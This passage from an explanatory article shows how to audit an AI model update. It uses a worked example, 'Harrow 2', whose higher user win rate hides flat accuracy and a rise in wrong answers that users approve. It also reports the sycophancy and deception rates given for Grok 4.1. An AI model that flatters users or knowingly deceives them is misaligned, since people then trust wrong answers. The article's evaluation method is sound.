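Other methods give almost the same number. The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* has 389, and a slightly different formula from Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, gives 388. The assumptions matter much more:

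- **Size of the rise.** Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 wrong answers per version, or 3,830 answers in all from each.
- **Accuracy.** If the models were right 80% of the time, finding 385 wrong answers would take 1,925 answers from each.
- **Discarded verdicts.** If the auditor expects to throw out 10% of verdicts because raters were careless, the target rises to 428.
- **Independence.** The formula assumes independent samples, but one rater's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

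The last of these is easy to overlook. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts from each rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 verdicts each and a correlation of only 0.05, the 385 becomes about 750. Test questions can also come in related groups. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

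Researchers use the simple formula for planning. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that telling 50% from 57% would take 796 responses per condition, but treated this as a rough guide because the study's observations weren't independent. Harrow's auditor avoids most of this problem by asking each app user to judge a single answer.

### What the audit finds

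Both versions answer the same 960 questions. Users judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Separately, experts who can consult official guidance compare 400 pairs of answers.

| Check | Harrow 1 | Harrow 2 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Example conversations only | Also trained on app users' choices | |
| Users' win rate | 40% | 60% | 2 points |
| Win rate adjusted for length and formatting | 45% | 55% | 3 points |
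| Experts' win rate | 49% | 51% | 5 points |
| Accuracy on known-answer questions | 60% | 61% | 3 points |
| Wrong answers that users approved (F) | 40% | 50% | 7 points |
| Benefit claims accepted first time, after 60 days | 71% | 70% | 3 points |

The margins in the last three rows are for the difference between the versions.

F rose by 10 points, and the true rise is probably between 3 and 17. Both versions got 283 of the questions wrong, and on those alone F rose from 41% to 50%, so the rise isn't just a result of Harrow 2 fixing Harrow 1's most obvious errors. Users approved 80% of right answers from either version. By the approval formula, overall approval therefore rose from 64% to 68%, while accuracy rose by one point. The share of approved answers that were right fell from 75% for Harrow 1 to 71% for Harrow 2.

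To learn whether preference training caused the rise, Harrow would have to run the same test on the copy it saved just before that training.

Adjusting for style halves the lead, from 70 rating points to 35. That drop is ambiguous by itself, since longer answers may be better. But the experts' interval runs from 46% to 56%, so they clearly don't share the users' 60% preference. They could check whatever the longer answers added, and were not impressed by it.

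The accuracy result is the most damaging to the announcement. Suppose users always chose the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise split evenly. Then

win rate = 50% + (gain in accuracy) / 2

To win 60% of comparisons through accuracy alone, Harrow 2 would have to be right 20 percentage points more often than Harrow 1. It was right one point more often on the 960 questions, which accounts for half a point of the ten by which its win rate exceeds 50%. This assumes that the questions resemble what users ask in the app, but they would have to be very unrepresentative to hide a gain of 20 points.

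Because both versions answered the same questions, the auditor can compare them question by question, as Miller recommends. On 192 questions, one version was right and the other was wrong. Harrow 2 was right on 101 of these and Harrow 1 on 91. This comparison gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated.

For the last check, Harrow randomly assigned 1,500 people to each version and looked up whether the benefits office accepted their claims without asking for corrections. The difference was −1 point, with an interval from −4 to +2. Harrow 2 may have slightly raised or lowered the acceptance rate, or left it unchanged.

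### A weighted score and a minimum standard

Harrow still has to decide whether to keep Harrow 2 in service. One way is to combine the results in a weighted score. *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (2025) explains that scores of this kind are compensatory, which means that a high result on one criterion can make up for a low one on another. Suppose Harrow gives 40% of the weight to the win rate, 30% to accuracy and 30% to the share of wrong answers that users rejected:

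Harrow 1: 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 52.0

Harrow 2: 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 61 + 0.3 × 50 = 57.3

Harrow 2 wins comfortably. With these weights, F could have risen to 67% before the errors outweighed the popularity.

Alternatively, Harrow could have set a minimum standard for each measure before seeing any results:

- The interval for the win rate must lie above 45%. Harrow 2's runs from 58% to 62%, so it passes.
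- The interval for accuracy must rule out a fall of 4 points. Harrow 2's lower end is a fall of about 2, so it passes.
- The interval for F must rule out a rise of 10 points. Harrow 2's upper end is a rise of 17, so it fails.

One failure now blocks the release, so the same results lead to the opposite decision. OpenAI adopted this kind of rule when it decided that behavioural problems could block a launch.

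The weighted verdict also depends on the choice of weights. Harrow 2 comes out ahead whenever the win rate has more than about 18% of the weight, with the rest split equally between accuracy and F. Arena's factuality ranking gives votes 75% of the weight.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines when a verdict would survive any reasonable choice of weights. It uses four criteria, each scored 1, 0 or −1. Suppose a release scores 1 on three criteria and −1 on the fourth, and every criterion must get at least a share ℓ of the weight. The least favourable weighting gives ℓ to each of the three passed criteria and the remaining 1 − 3ℓ to the failed one, for a total of 3ℓ − (1 − 3ℓ) = 6ℓ − 1. This is positive only if ℓ is above one-sixth. If people may reasonably give some criteria less weight than that, some defensible weighting rejects the release.

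A different kind of average doesn't solve the problem. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily than an ordinary average does. With the weights above, Harrow 2 still wins, by 57.1 to 51.0. The paper also proposes capping the final score of any release that breaks certain rules. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking AI tools for medical research, likewise rejects any tool that fails an essential check, regardless of its score.

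A version that is no different from Harrow 1 can also fail minimum standards. With samples of this size, such a version would have roughly an 80% chance of meeting the standard for accuracy and the same chance for F. If the two results were independent, it would fail at least one standard more than a third of the time. Doubling the number of questions would cut that failure rate to about 5%.

A standard can also measure the wrong thing. If Harrow 2 had been right 80% of the time with F still at 50%, it would have failed the standard for F even though only 10% of its answers would have been both wrong and approved, against 16% for Harrow 1. A limit on the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved would avoid this. The actual Harrow 2 is worse than Harrow 1 on that measure too, at 19.5%.

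Using both methods in turn is probably most sensible. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends screening options against minimum standards first, then comparing only those that pass with a weighted score. It adds that nobody should mark a standard as met when the data are missing, which would matter if Harrow had never measured F.

This choice came up in practice when xAI released Grok 4.1. Besides the 64.78% win rate, xAI said that hallucinations had fallen threefold, according to *Grok 4.1 arrives with free access* (Çıtak, 2025). But xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) also covered sycophancy and deception, and defined deception as knowingly making false statements meant to be believed. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the deception rate rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for the thinking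 version of Grok 4.1 and 0.46 for the non-thinking version. Sycophancy rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in the thinking version, and Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* gives 0.23 for the non-thinking version.

That release would have passed under many weighted scores, but not under a standard that allowed no large rise in sycophancy. The comparison isn't exact, because the version that lost the user votes may not have been the Grok 4 in the model card. The training still fits the pattern. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* reports that xAI trained the model for qualities such as style and personality, using other AI models to grade its answers. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) listed sycophancy among harmful tendencies and described penalising such tendencies in training.

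### A version for one day

Someone with a day and a few hundred answers can still test the main claim:

1. Ask the developer how it trained and chose the model, and whether the win rate excludes ties.
2. Collect 200 questions that official guidance answers clearly, and put each one to both versions.
3. Grade the 400 answers against the guidance and compare the versions question by question. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates the intervals.
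4. Have four colleagues who haven't seen the guidance judge 100 answers each, never the same question twice. At two minutes an answer, this takes them under three and a half hours.

In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions could reliably detect accuracy differences no smaller than 13.2 points. Having each model answer every question ten times lowered that limit to 7.5 points. Both limits are far too high for detecting a one-point gain. But if accuracy alone explains a 60% win rate, the gain must be 20 points, and 200 questions are enough to test for that.

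The check on F is much weaker. At 60% accuracy, each version would give about 80 wrong answers, enough to reliably detect a rise of about 22 points. A rise of 10 points would be significant only about a quarter of the time. Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating this in advance when the full sample can't be obtained, so that people know what the study could have found. If F shows no clear change, Lee's term "underpowered" is the right description, because the test was too small to provide much evidence either way.

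### Wording the result

Harrow can keep the 60% in its announcement but has to drop "more accurate". It shouldn't replace that with "equally accurate" either, since a non-significant difference may be a real one that the sample was too small to detect, as Gan points out. These three sentences stay within the evidence:

- "In 2,000 blind comparisons, excluding ties, users of our app preferred Harrow 2's answer to Harrow 1's 60% of the time, or about 55% after adjustment for length and formatting; we trained Harrow 2 on similar users' choices."
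- "On 960 tax and benefits questions with established answers, Harrow 2 was right 61% of the time and Harrow 1 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance."
- "Users approved 50% of Harrow 2's wrong answers and 40% of Harrow 1's, so a user's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it was before."
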